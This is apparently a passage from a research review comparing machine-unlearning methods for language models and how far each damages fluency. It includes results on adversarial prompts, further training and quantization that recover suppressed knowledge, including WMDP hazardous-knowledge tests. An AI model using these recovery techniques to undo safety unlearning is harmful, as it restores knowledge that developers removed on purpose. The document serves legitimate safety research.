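DPO's good result here is compatible with its loss of factuality in RWKU because the two studies trained and tested models differently. RWKU trained models to prefer invented answers and tested general knowledge, while Fan and colleagues trained them to prefer refusals and tested mathematics and instruction-following. Fan and colleagues' written tests could also miss over-refusal on factual questions. Yuan and colleagues found that refusals spread easily to trivia but hardly affected school mathematics.

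Results on BLUR, a test that mixes forgotten and ordinary questions, also suggest that NPO can harm written answers. Ling and colleagues measured how much each model's answers to ordinary questions overlapped with the original model's. The overlap was 0.19 for NPO, 0.23 for gradient ascent and 0.56 for RMU, so neither NPO nor gradient ascent kept much of the original answers. The small difference between those two doesn't rank them fairly, because NPO had suppressed somewhat more of the forget-set answers.

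On the MUSE benchmark, Ling and colleagues also compare gradient ascent and NPO when both have the retain term that penalises departures from the original model's predictions. On news articles, the two are nearly indistinguishable:

| Test set and method | Verbatim recall of forgotten text | Knowledge of forgotten text | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, gradient ascent | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
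| News, NPO | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 |
| News, retrained model | 20.2 | 32.3 | 54.4 |
| Books, gradient ascent | 16.0 | 21.9 | 37.2 |
| Books, NPO | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| Books, retrained model | 14.2 | 29.2 | 69.1 |

NPO retained more knowledge in the books test, but it also suppressed slightly less. When both methods use the same retain term and reach similar levels of forgetting, NPO's advantage can almost disappear. These scores do not measure fluency directly, so they do not show whether one model's answers read better than the other's.

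### A hundred deletion requests

A company would receive deletion requests over months or years, and damage too small to notice after one request could build up. In *ICU-Bench*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested this with a hundred requests in a row on two models that accept images as well as text. They invented 1,000 people, each with a medical report or an employment contract, and trained the models on the documents. Each request covered seven of these people.

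The table shows how well one of the models, LLaVA-1.5, answered general questions about images. The untouched model scored 69.3.

| Requests so far | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent with a retain term | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.7 | 67.2 | 68.8 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 66.7 | no valid result |
| 20 | 0.7 | 65.8 | no valid result |
| 100 | 0.1 | 63.6 | no valid result |

A missing result means training became unstable or the model collapsed. After the first request, gradient ascent looked safe but had achieved little, lowering accuracy on image questions about the seven people only from 64.7% to 61.7%. By the tenth request, accuracy on the people to be forgotten was zero, and the model had also lost most of its general ability.

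The other model, Qwen2-VL, was more fragile. Its general score fell from 76.8 to 24.3 after a single request with gradient ascent. With a retain term added, it fell to 44.7 after a hundred requests. NPO gave no valid result on this model by the tenth request either.

NPO fails even though its loss is designed to put less weight on an answer as that answer becomes unlikely. The loss sets this weight for each answer separately. A new request brings answers that the model still knows, so their weights start near one, however much earlier requests have changed the model. Nothing in the loss therefore limits the total change over a hundred requests.

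Wang and colleagues also had a judge model rate the readability of written answers from 0 to 2, and found that the choice of retain term affected which answers became unreadable. With the ordinary prediction loss as the retain term, gradient ascent's score for answers about forgotten people fell from 1.46 after ten requests to 0.13 after a hundred, and its score for answers about people to be remembered fell from 1.50 to 1.04. With the penalty for departing from the original predictions, answers about forgotten people were poor from the start, at 0.47, but those about other people still scored 1.72 at the end.

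Some of the deleted knowledge also came back. With the second retain term, accuracy on previously forgotten people rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points from one group of ten requests to the next, counting any fall as zero. Wang and colleagues did not test rejection tuning or DPO, so it is unknown whether a model would stay fluent after a hundred requests with either method.

### What the models still know

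Rejection tuning suppressed Llama 3's answers to RWKU's questions far more than its answers to the gap sentences. The other methods suppressed both more evenly:

| Method | Questions | Gaps | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 76.4 | 85.9 | 77.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 31.6 | 39.1 | 46.7 |
| DPO | 38.5 | 46.3 | 41.6 |
| NPO | 21.0 | 33.4 | 24.8 |
| Rejection tuning | 13.4 | 72.7 | 22.8 |

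Rejection tuning resisted the adversarial prompts best, most likely because these prompts still contain a question that the model can refuse. Gradient ascent resisted them least. The most effective prompts for drawing out suppressed facts included commands placed before the question, encouraging phrases after it, multiple-choice options and requests to identify the person from a description.

The combined forget score hides these patterns. Rejection tuning appears to forget more than gradient ascent (33.1 against 41.9, where lower means more forgetting) because more than half of RWKU's forget probes are adversarial prompts. But gradient ascent did far better at stopping the model from completing sentences about a person.

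Jin and colleagues also measured the model's loss on passages about each person. The loss was 226.7 before unlearning and 222.7 after rejection tuning, so the tuned model predicted the passages slightly better. It rose to 258.6 after gradient ascent and 278.9 after NPO. These results support the view that rejection tuning mainly changes how a model begins its reply to a question.

In the TOFU relearning test, where further training quickly restored suppressed answers, DareU resisted better than gradient ascent, NPO and DPO with refusals. The curves are harder to interpret because they show each model's gain from its own starting point. The retrained model starts at 0.38 because plausible guesses share words with the true answers, while the gradient ascent model starts at zero because it writes only gibberish. Much of the gradient ascent model's early gain could come from learning to write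 sentences again. Similarly, the DPO model starts at 0.03 and has to stop refusing before it can score, which could account for much of its early gain.

In Fan and colleagues' experiments, further training on forget-set text restored some knowledge whichever family of methods had been used, but gradient ascent with a retain term, NPO and SimNPO generally resisted this better than RMU and DPO. This advantage could disappear when the further training was on unrelated tasks, such as mathematics or judging the sentiment of a sentence. After such training, NPO was less robust than RMU on the multiple-choice test.

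Under adversarial prompts, the gradient ascent family again leaked less than RMU and similar methods. Fan and colleagues suggest this may be because models trained with gradient ascent methods write too poorly to reveal the knowledge they retain. If so, part of their apparent security comes from the same damage that makes them less useful.

Unlearning can also weaken without any further training. Xu and colleagues changed the numerical precision of their unlearned models' parameters, and forgetting scores dropped by 9.7% for gradient ascent and 18.2% for NPO. This is probably because unlearning had made many small changes to the parameters, and rounding reversed some of them.

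Fan and colleagues found much less of a problem on WMDP. Rounding each parameter to only four bits left models trained with the gradient ascent family of methods largely unaffected. Models trained with RMU and the refusal methods appeared to forget slightly more, but their general ability fell further, so compression may have just made them worse at answering. Fan and colleagues report that suppression generally survives this rounding better when it targets knowledge of a subject than when it targets texts. This may partly explain why the two studies differ, since Xu and colleagues worked with a small set of question-answer pairs that they had recently taught the model.

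### Whether the output reveals unlearning

A model's answers often reveal that it has unlearned something. Mekala and colleagues had already shown that gibberish can reveal a deletion, and *De-attribute to Forget* raises the same privacy concern about refusals, which make it obvious who asked for their data to be removed. Fluent made-up answers, such as AltPO's, are harder to spot.

The signs are usually strongest near the forgotten topic. The "saaaa" reply came after a harmless note about biosecurity, so someone could notice that something was wrong without knowing the deleted facts. A fully collapsed model gives visibly damaged replies to almost any prompt, but the replies alone do not show which text the developer tried to remove.

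Someone who can see the model's probabilities has more evidence of unlearning. After gradient ascent on Wikipedia pages, Llama 3's loss was about 1,641 on passages about the forgotten person and 766 on unrelated passages, up from roughly 230 on both. A lack of training data about the person would not explain such a high loss on the passages about them.

*De-attribute to Forget* measured such traces on 400 scientific abstracts that Llama 2 was meant to forget. It used a membership test, which predicts whether a text was in the training data from the probabilities the model assigns to it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the test always ranks training texts above unseen ones.

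| Model | Membership test | ROUGE on other abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Retrained | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| SCRUB | 0.03 | 0.43 |

Gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model on the membership test, but the model it produced had lost most of its ability to continue other abstracts. SCRUB, which pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones, went too far. Its score of 0.03 means that the forgotten abstracts almost always looked less familiar than texts outside the training data, so an outsider could identify them by reversing the test.

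## Whether suppressing knowledge must damage language

Most of the methods compared so far damaged language somewhere, and arguably they had to. Texts state facts in ordinary words, so training against the text also trains against the language. Training that only lowers the probability of the forbidden answer can shift that probability to any other output, including gibberish. Forgetting improves as the forbidden answer becomes less likely, so a developer who wants thorough forgetting has to keep lowering its probability. If all of this is true, a better method can only reduce or slow the damage.

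Researchers have built methods that avoid each step of this argument, and those methods are the best test of it.

### Penalising only the words that state the fact

In the answer "His first novel was *Carrie*", only the title states the fact. Eldan and Russinovich objected that gradient ascent penalises ordinary phrases such as "my name is" along with the names. A method could penalise only the words that state the fact and leave those phrases alone.

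Zhou, Zytko and colleagues tried this on TOFU in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025). They had ChatGPT mark the words in each forget-set answer that directly answer the question, such as an occupation or a place. Three separate marking runs on the smallest forget set overlapped by 87–91%. They then had Llama 2 forget ten authors, applying each method both to whole answers and to the marked words alone. These unlearning runs had no retain term. Before unlearning, the model had a utility of 0.76.

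| Method | Forget quality, whole answers | Utility, whole answers | Forget quality, marked words | Utility, marked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| NPO | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| SimNPO | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.36 |

Gradient ascent on the marked words preserved three-quarters of the model's utility, so penalising ordinary words causes much of the method's usual harm. But its forget quality stayed below the threshold of 0.05. With NPO, the model forgot equally well with or without the marking, and sparing the ordinary words raised utility only from 0.11 to 0.21. On a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, the marking barely helped, raising utility after NPO from 0.00 to 0.02.

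Zhou and colleagues found that the loss rose during negative preference optimisation (NPO) even on the unmarked words, which the training did not target. All words depend on the same parameters, so a method can damage ordinary words without penalising them.

The researchers therefore added ordinary training on the unmarked words, which kept their loss low. They also replaced NPO's penalty with one based on the raw logits of the marked tokens $u$:

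$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\ln\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|u|}\sum_{i\in u}\big(z_i^{\text{ref}} - z_i\big)\right)\right]$$

Here $z_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the token's logit in the original model and $z_i$ is its current logit. NPO can lower a token's probability by raising the logits of other tokens, which disturbs the rest of the distribution. The new loss falls only when the token's own logit falls. A model could reduce this loss without forgetting anything by lowering every logit equally, which would leave all the probabilities unchanged. This evidently didn't happen, because the combined method, targeted preference optimisation (TPO), reached a forget quality of 0.96 with a utility of 0.67.

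TPO did much worse on the longer texts of the MUSE benchmark. Without a retain term, its utility was zero on both news and books, as it was for gradient ascent and NPO. The marking was cruder because the books were too long for ChatGPT, so a small model tried to guess each word from its context. Any word it got wrong counted as unwanted. The researchers also gave the training on ordinary words a weight of at most 0.01. The failure may therefore be due more to these settings than to selective training in general.

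Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, do without a second model to mark the words. They observe that even in a text the model has memorised, names, dates and events tend to be less likely than the words around them. SHRED ranks the tokens of each forget-set text by the probability the original model gives them, and treats the least likely share, usually half, as the positions $F$ to suppress. It then builds a target for every position:

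$$q_t(j) \propto \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t\in F \text{ and } j = x_t \\ p_{\text{ref}}(j\mid x_{<t}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$. At a suppressed position, the target removes that token and divides its probability proportionally among the other likely tokens. At every other position, the target is the original model's prediction. The ordinary words in the forget set therefore serve as a retain set, so SHRED doesn't need a separate one.

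The share of tokens that SHRED suppresses is adjustable, which allows a direct test of whether selection matters. Hu and colleagues varied this share from 10% to 100% on TOFU, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. Suppressing every token gave a worse trade-off between forgetting and utility than suppressing 50–75% of them. This is better evidence than a comparison between methods that differ in several ways.

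After SHRED made a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters forget 20 invented authors, the average probability of the forgotten answers was 0.055, and the model's utility score was about as high as before. But the probability of correct answers about the remaining invented authors fell from 0.99 to 0.74, while for real authors it rose from 0.07 to 0.25. Utility is a harmonic mean, so a gain on a very low number can outweigh a larger loss on a high one.

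The SHRED model's sample answer is readable but still contains part of the suppressed fact. When asked for Rajeev Majumdar's date of birth, the model generated "The celebrated Author was born on March 25, 1951." The true date was June 9, 1951, so the year was still correct. A model retrained without data about the author gave August 12, 1971. Gradient ascent with a retain term produced about 60 copies of a Cyrillic token.

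Hu and colleagues tested whether SHRED preserves language only by leaving the knowledge in place. They trained the unlearned models on 40 of the 400 forgotten question-answer pairs. The average probability of the forgotten answers then rose by 0.15 after SHRED, 0.47 after NPO and 0.67 after RMU, compared with 0.05 for the retrained model. SHRED therefore left some recoverable knowledge, but far less than NPO and RMU, which also did more harm to the model's utility when the researchers repeated the unlearning over several rounds.

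### Blurring the model's attention

A method can also target facts without choosing any words. Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, use the attention mechanism, through which a model draws on earlier parts of the text. At each position, the model gives every earlier token a score $s_j$, turns the scores into weights and mixes information from the tokens accordingly. Attention smoothing divides the scores by a temperature τ:

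$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

Suppose three earlier tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0. At the normal temperature of 1, their weights are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At 2.3, one of the settings in the experiments, they are 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. The model still attends most to the first token, but gives more weight to the other two.

The idea is that recalling a fact about a particular person depends on attending closely to the right words, whereas a word such as "the" is easy to predict even when attention is diffuse. Zare Zade and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4o separate the factual tokens in TOFU answers from the grammatical ones. As the temperature rose, the loss increased much more on the factual tokens. Very high temperatures make the output incoherent, so the developer has to choose an intermediate one. Results on the ten-author task were stable at temperatures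 from 2.0 to 2.8.

The blurred model serves only as a teacher. The researchers train the real model, with its attention unchanged, to imitate the teacher's predictions on the forget set, and add a retain term for everything else. The table shows results for Llama 2 after forgetting 20 TOFU authors. *Forget efficacy* combines several measures of forgetting with a measure of token variety in the reply, so repetitive gibberish scores badly.

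| Method | Utility | Forget efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 75.9 | 3.2 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 50.3 | 0.0 |
| NPO with a retain term | 56.6 | 73.0 |
| Rejection tuning with answer preservation | 74.2 | 61.3 |
| Attention smoothing with a retain term | 73.8 | 78.7 |

Attention smoothing suppressed more knowledge than NPO and lowered the model's utility by about 2 points, compared with 19 for NPO. Smoothing attention only in layers 6 to 8 gave nearly the same results, which suggests that recalling these facts depends heavily on a few early layers.

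Training against a whole text penalises ordinary language, but suppressing the fact doesn't require training against all of it. Selection cannot be given all the credit for preserving fluency, because SHRED and attention smoothing also give the model a complete set of probabilities to imitate, which gradient ascent and NPO do not.

### Giving the probability a destination

The effect of having such a target is clearest in UNDIAL, a method from Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, that originally treated all words alike. It subtracts a fixed amount γ from the logit of the token $y$ that follows in the forget-set text, converts the result to probabilities and trains the model to match them:

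$$p_{\text{target}} = \text{softmax}(z_{\text{ref}} - \gamma\, e_y)$$

Here $e_y$ is one for the token $y$ and zero for every other token. In the earlier example, four tokens had probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and three steps of gradient ascent against the first token changed them to 0.07, 0.84, 0.07 and 0.01. With γ = 3, the UNDIAL target is 0.07, 0.70, 0.19 and 0.05. The first token loses about as much in both cases, but UNDIAL divides the freed probability among the other tokens in proportion to their original probabilities, while gradient ascent gives it all to the second token, the most likely of them. UNDIAL training also has an end point, because the gradient shrinks as the model approaches the target.

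Dong and colleagues tested this on passages that GPT-Neo had memorised during its original training. They measured how much of the passages the unlearned model still reproduced, then had it continue Wikipedia text. They scored the continuations with MAUVE, which compares them as a group with human writing and gives a higher score for a closer match. The table shows results for the version with 125 million parameters.

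| Method | Passages reproduced | MAUVE | Repetition | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.202 | 0.718 | 0.035 | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent, 3 passes | 0.092 | 0.119 | 0.163 | 10.5 |
| Gradient ascent, 5 passes | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.990 | 3.4 |
| NPO, 1 pass | 0.114 | 0.685 | 0.077 | 26.5 |
| NPO, 2 passes | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.138 | 17.7 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 | 0.010 | 32.6 |
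| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 | 0.005 | 65.6 |

When the methods had roughly halved the memorised text, models trained with NPO and UNDIAL produced about equally fluent writing. With more suppression, fluency collapsed under NPO but not under UNDIAL. The model with the lowest perplexity in the table produced "the the the", so perplexity is again a poor guide to fluency.

UNDIAL still lost over a third of its MAUVE score at γ = 10. The target may explain part of this loss. If "the" has a probability of 0.95 because hardly anything else would fit, subtracting 10 from its logit lowers that probability to less than 0.001, so UNDIAL trains the model to almost never write the word that belongs there. Dong and colleagues found that training only on nouns and named entities preserved writing quality better at the same level of suppression. Giving the model a target therefore prevents loops, but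 the target also has to make sense as language.

Xu and colleagues' method, ReLearn, gives the model replacement answers to learn, and its answers kept high fluency ratings in their comparison. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrites each forget-set question in four ways: changing the wording, adding a situation, adding noise, and approaching the same fact from another angle, such as asking for the parts of an email address instead of the address. It then writes a relevant but deliberately vague answer, such as "Isabella Marquez can be reached through conventional electronic communication channels." Xu and colleagues then check the new answers for private details and have any that fail rewritten.

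The researchers also split the vague answers into a beginning and an ending, and train the model to complete them. This matters because rejection-tuned models often refuse a question but still complete a sentence containing the fact. They mix in an equal number of general questions, and the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ReLearn}} = \ell_{\text{vague and general}} + \ell_{\text{retain}} + \text{KL}_{\text{retain}}$$

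where the last term penalises changes from the original model's predictions on the retain set. All three terms train towards normal text. None of them explicitly lowers the forbidden answer, which becomes less likely only because another answer takes its place.

GPT-4o rated the fluency of Llama 2's answers about forgotten TOFU authors at 4.76 out of 5 after ReLearn, compared with 4.88 before. But ReLearn forgot slightly less than NPO. Xu and colleagues count an answer as forgotten if it omits most of the key details or contradicts the truth. By that measure, ReLearn forgot 81% of the TOFU answers and 88% of those in KnowUnDo, while NPO with the cross-entropy retain term forgot 99–100%. Gibberish also counts as forgotten, which inflates NPO's scores, but 12–19% of ReLearn's answers still contained too many of the facts to count as forgotten.

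ReLearn used two retain terms and general questions, whereas each rival had a single retain term, so some of its advantage probably comes from these additions rather than from the vague answers. Preparing the data and training took about four hours for KnowUnDo, and the rewriting used over a million input tokens.

The simplest fixed target is a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. *Label smoothing* mixes this distribution with the usual training target, which puts all the probability on one token. A method from Yuan and colleagues uses the uniform distribution alone for forget-set answers, training the model towards maximum uncertainty. Like UNDIAL, it has a fixed target, but a model that reached it would choose its words at random. In Zare Zade and colleagues' tests with a retain term, the method preserved utility well, scoring 73.4 after forgetting 20 TOFU authors, but its forget efficacy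 fell from 75.0 for two authors to 46.0 for 20. A fixed target makes training stable, but it doesn't ensure that the model forgets or that its answers make sense.

### How unlikely a forgotten answer should be

Gradient ascent and NPO both treat a lower probability for the forget-set answer as progress, but a model retrained without the forget set does not give those answers the lowest possible probability. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* reports the probabilities that a retrained Llama 2 assigned to the true answers about 20 TOFU authors it had never seen, and they varied widely. Some answers are easy to guess from the question or from what the model knows about other authors. Lowering every probability as far as possible therefore moves the model away from the retrained model that unlearning should imitate.

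An example from the same paper shows what the usual loss rewards. The question is which book by Edward Patrick Sullivan, an invented author, most clearly reflects his father's work as a radiologist. The original model scored three replies by log-likelihood, and a classifier estimated how strongly each pointed to Sullivan's data.

| Reply | Log-likelihood | Attribution to Sullivan |
|---|---|---|
| The original model's correct answer, *Nell: A Tale of Emerald Isle* | −0.0074 | 0.9998 |
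| The retrained model's invention, *The X-Ray of Shadows* | −0.9984 | 0.0061 |
| A collapsed model's "keen keen keen" | −1.5005 | 0.2824 |

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the correct answer but does not score what the model writes instead. Its loss therefore does not favour a sensible invented answer over nonsense such as "keen keen keen".

DareU, the paper's method, bases its reward on this attribution score, so reinforcement learning makes answers with low attribution more likely. The target score is zero for every answer, however easy the fact is to guess, so the developer does not have to choose a separate loss for each one. Another term keeps the model's behaviour on the retain set close to the original.

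DareU's reward is only slightly higher for the invented answer, *The X-Ray of Shadows*, than for the gibberish "keen keen keen". The reward is based on the logarithm of one minus the attribution score. Before scaling and clipping, this logarithm is about −8.5 for the correct answer, −0.33 for the gibberish and −0.006 for the invented answer, so nearly all the improvement comes from abandoning the correct answer. A penalty on large changes to the model's predictions is probably much of the reason the replacement stays readable.

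The classifier is also imperfect, identifying the right author for 88% of the original model's answers. To check that the model had not merely learned to evade this classifier, the researchers measured attribution with a different one. The score fell from 0.82 to 0.42, which is a substantial drop but still far from zero.

Matching a retrained model may not be enough for a developer who wants to suppress dangerous knowledge, since the retrained model may still guess correctly. But further suppression stops helping once the model gives the true answer no more probability than several false ones, because its output then no longer singles out the truth. Lowering the true answer's probability far below that of the false ones lets someone identify it as the option the model is least likely to give.

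### Knowledge from pre-training

The simplest evidence against the claim that suppressing knowledge must damage language is that models retrained without the forgotten facts write normally. The best reply is that TOFU's retrained model learned to write during pre-training, the long first stage on a vast collection of text, while the invented authors were added later in a short round of fine-tuning. Leaving out 20 of them could hardly affect its English. But a model learns about Stephen King during pre-training, from many documents that also teach it about films, publishing and English prose, so suppressing that knowledge may disturb much more.

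For some facts from pre-training, an unlearned model can be compared with one that never saw them. Hu and colleagues tested SHRED on Hubble, a set of 8-billion-parameter models that a team including three of them had pre-trained from scratch with and without certain inserted texts. In a test on facts about people and other entities, the model that had seen the texts reproduced them perfectly, scoring 1.000, and the model that had not seen them scored 0.119. SHRED lowered the first model's score to 0.113. That model's accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, was 0.501 before unlearning and 0.512 after, compared with 0.515 for the model that had never seen the facts.

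In this case, neither lacking the facts nor suppressing them visibly harmed the model. But MMLU is a weak test of writing, and deliberately inserted texts are probably less connected to the rest of what a model knows than facts about a famous novelist are. Not every method suppressed the facts easily, either, and NPO with a retain term lowered the score only to 0.964.

The passages in Dong and colleagues' GPT-Neo experiments also came from pre-training, and the damage was smaller in larger models. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, UNDIAL cut the reproduction of memorised passages from 0.389 to 0.089, while MAUVE fell only from 0.800 to 0.774 and repetition hardly changed. But the experiments targeted exact passages, and one example in the paper is the header of a software translation file. A model can stop reciting such a header without losing any knowledge it uses elsewhere.

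Zare Zade and colleagues came closer to testing the hard case. They chose real people about whom a model had already learned a lot, and used the model's answers about them as the forget set. The table also shows how well the model still answered questions about other, similar people.

| Method | Other people | Forget efficacy | School mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 61.4 | 36.8 | 75.5 | 63.8 |
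| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 21.8 | 65.7 | 27.1 | 58.8 |
| NPO with a retain term | 21.4 | 71.4 | 69.3 | 53.5 |
| Rejection tuning with a retain term | 0.0 | 78.4 | 74.5 | 62.5 |
| Rejection tuning with answer preservation | 52.8 | 78.0 | 73.2 | 62.0 |
| Attention smoothing with a matching term | 55.8 | 79.6 | 68.8 | 62.9 |

Every method harmed something here, including attention smoothing, which had caused almost no harm on TOFU. It lowered the mathematics score by almost 7 points, or almost 12 when the researchers used the ordinary prediction loss as the retain term. The mathematics problems are unrelated to the people in the forget set, but they require the model to keep track of earlier numbers as it writes out a solution. Training a model to imitate blurred attention could plausibly interfere with that.

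It is less clear whether this shows entanglement. If knowledge of these people were inseparable from arithmetic, suppressing it should have reduced arithmetic performance under any method. Rejection tuning with answer preservation reached almost the same forget efficacy, but arithmetic fell by only about 2 points. However, rejection tuning often changes only how a model begins its replies, so it may have preserved arithmetic by leaving the entangled knowledge intact.

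The case for entanglement is stronger when the target is a whole subject. When Hu and colleagues tried SHRED on the computer-security part of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, accuracy fell by only 3 to 5 points. More aggressive settings lowered it further, but the model's MMLU score then collapsed. Zhou and colleagues expect the same difficulty for their method, because knowledge of a subject is spread across many combinations of words rather than contained in particular ones.

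Hu and colleagues suggest another reason: the forget texts don't contain most of what the test covers. Only 46% of the correct answers shared a longer word with those texts. The researchers examined five of these matches and found that four were coincidences. In one of the four, the answer was about special characters in passwords, and the matching text used "specially" in a discussion of memory in Android devices. They estimate that the texts could have taught the answers to about 10–15% of the questions. Five examples are too few for a firm estimate, but the mismatch is clear. To lower the score much further, a method has to impair the model's reasoning about computer security in general, which can easily worsen its answers to harmless questions too.

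### The cost of lacking a fact

An unlearned model may do worse than the untouched model at some tasks because it lacks the suppressed fact, and the training that suppressed the fact may also do harm of its own. Where a model retrained without the data exists, the gap between it and the untouched model is the effect of not having the data, and any further loss in the unlearned model comes from the method.

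| Test | Untouched | Retrained | NPO | Method designed to limit damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, ten authors: utility | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.67 (TPO) |
| MUSE books: knowledge to keep | 69.4 | 69.0 | 10.6 | 40.2 (TPO) |
| Hubble, inserted facts: MMLU | 0.501 | 0.515 | 0.503 | 0.512 (SHRED) |

In all three tests, lacking the data did almost no harm. On TOFU, nearly all the damage came from the suppression training, and most of it was avoidable. NPO and TPO had a retain term in the books test but not on TOFU, yet even TPO lost over 40% of the knowledge that retraining would have preserved in the books test, so avoiding the damage remains unsolved for long texts. NPO's good score on Hubble is weak evidence because NPO had suppressed so little there.

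These are measures of knowledge and not of fluency, but the earlier gibberish counts on TOFU point the same way.

The retrained model is also an imperfect baseline, because ordinary fine-tuning can do harm. Hu and colleagues asked their TOFU models who wrote *Train to Pakistan*, a real novel by Khushwant Singh. The untouched model and the one retrained without the 20 authors both gave the wrong name, while the SHRED model answered correctly. Hu and colleagues think training on thousands of questions about invented authors had displaced knowledge of real ones, and SHRED partly reversed this. A developer who compared SHRED only with the retrained model would count that recovery as a benefit of forgetting, when it mostly repaired damage from the earlier fine-tuning.

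Missing data would impair a model's writing if the forget set were large or distinctive enough. A model retrained without any legal contracts would probably write poor contracts, and one retrained without any French would write no French. But a model does not need facts about twenty invented authors, or a few facts about a novelist, to form a sentence.
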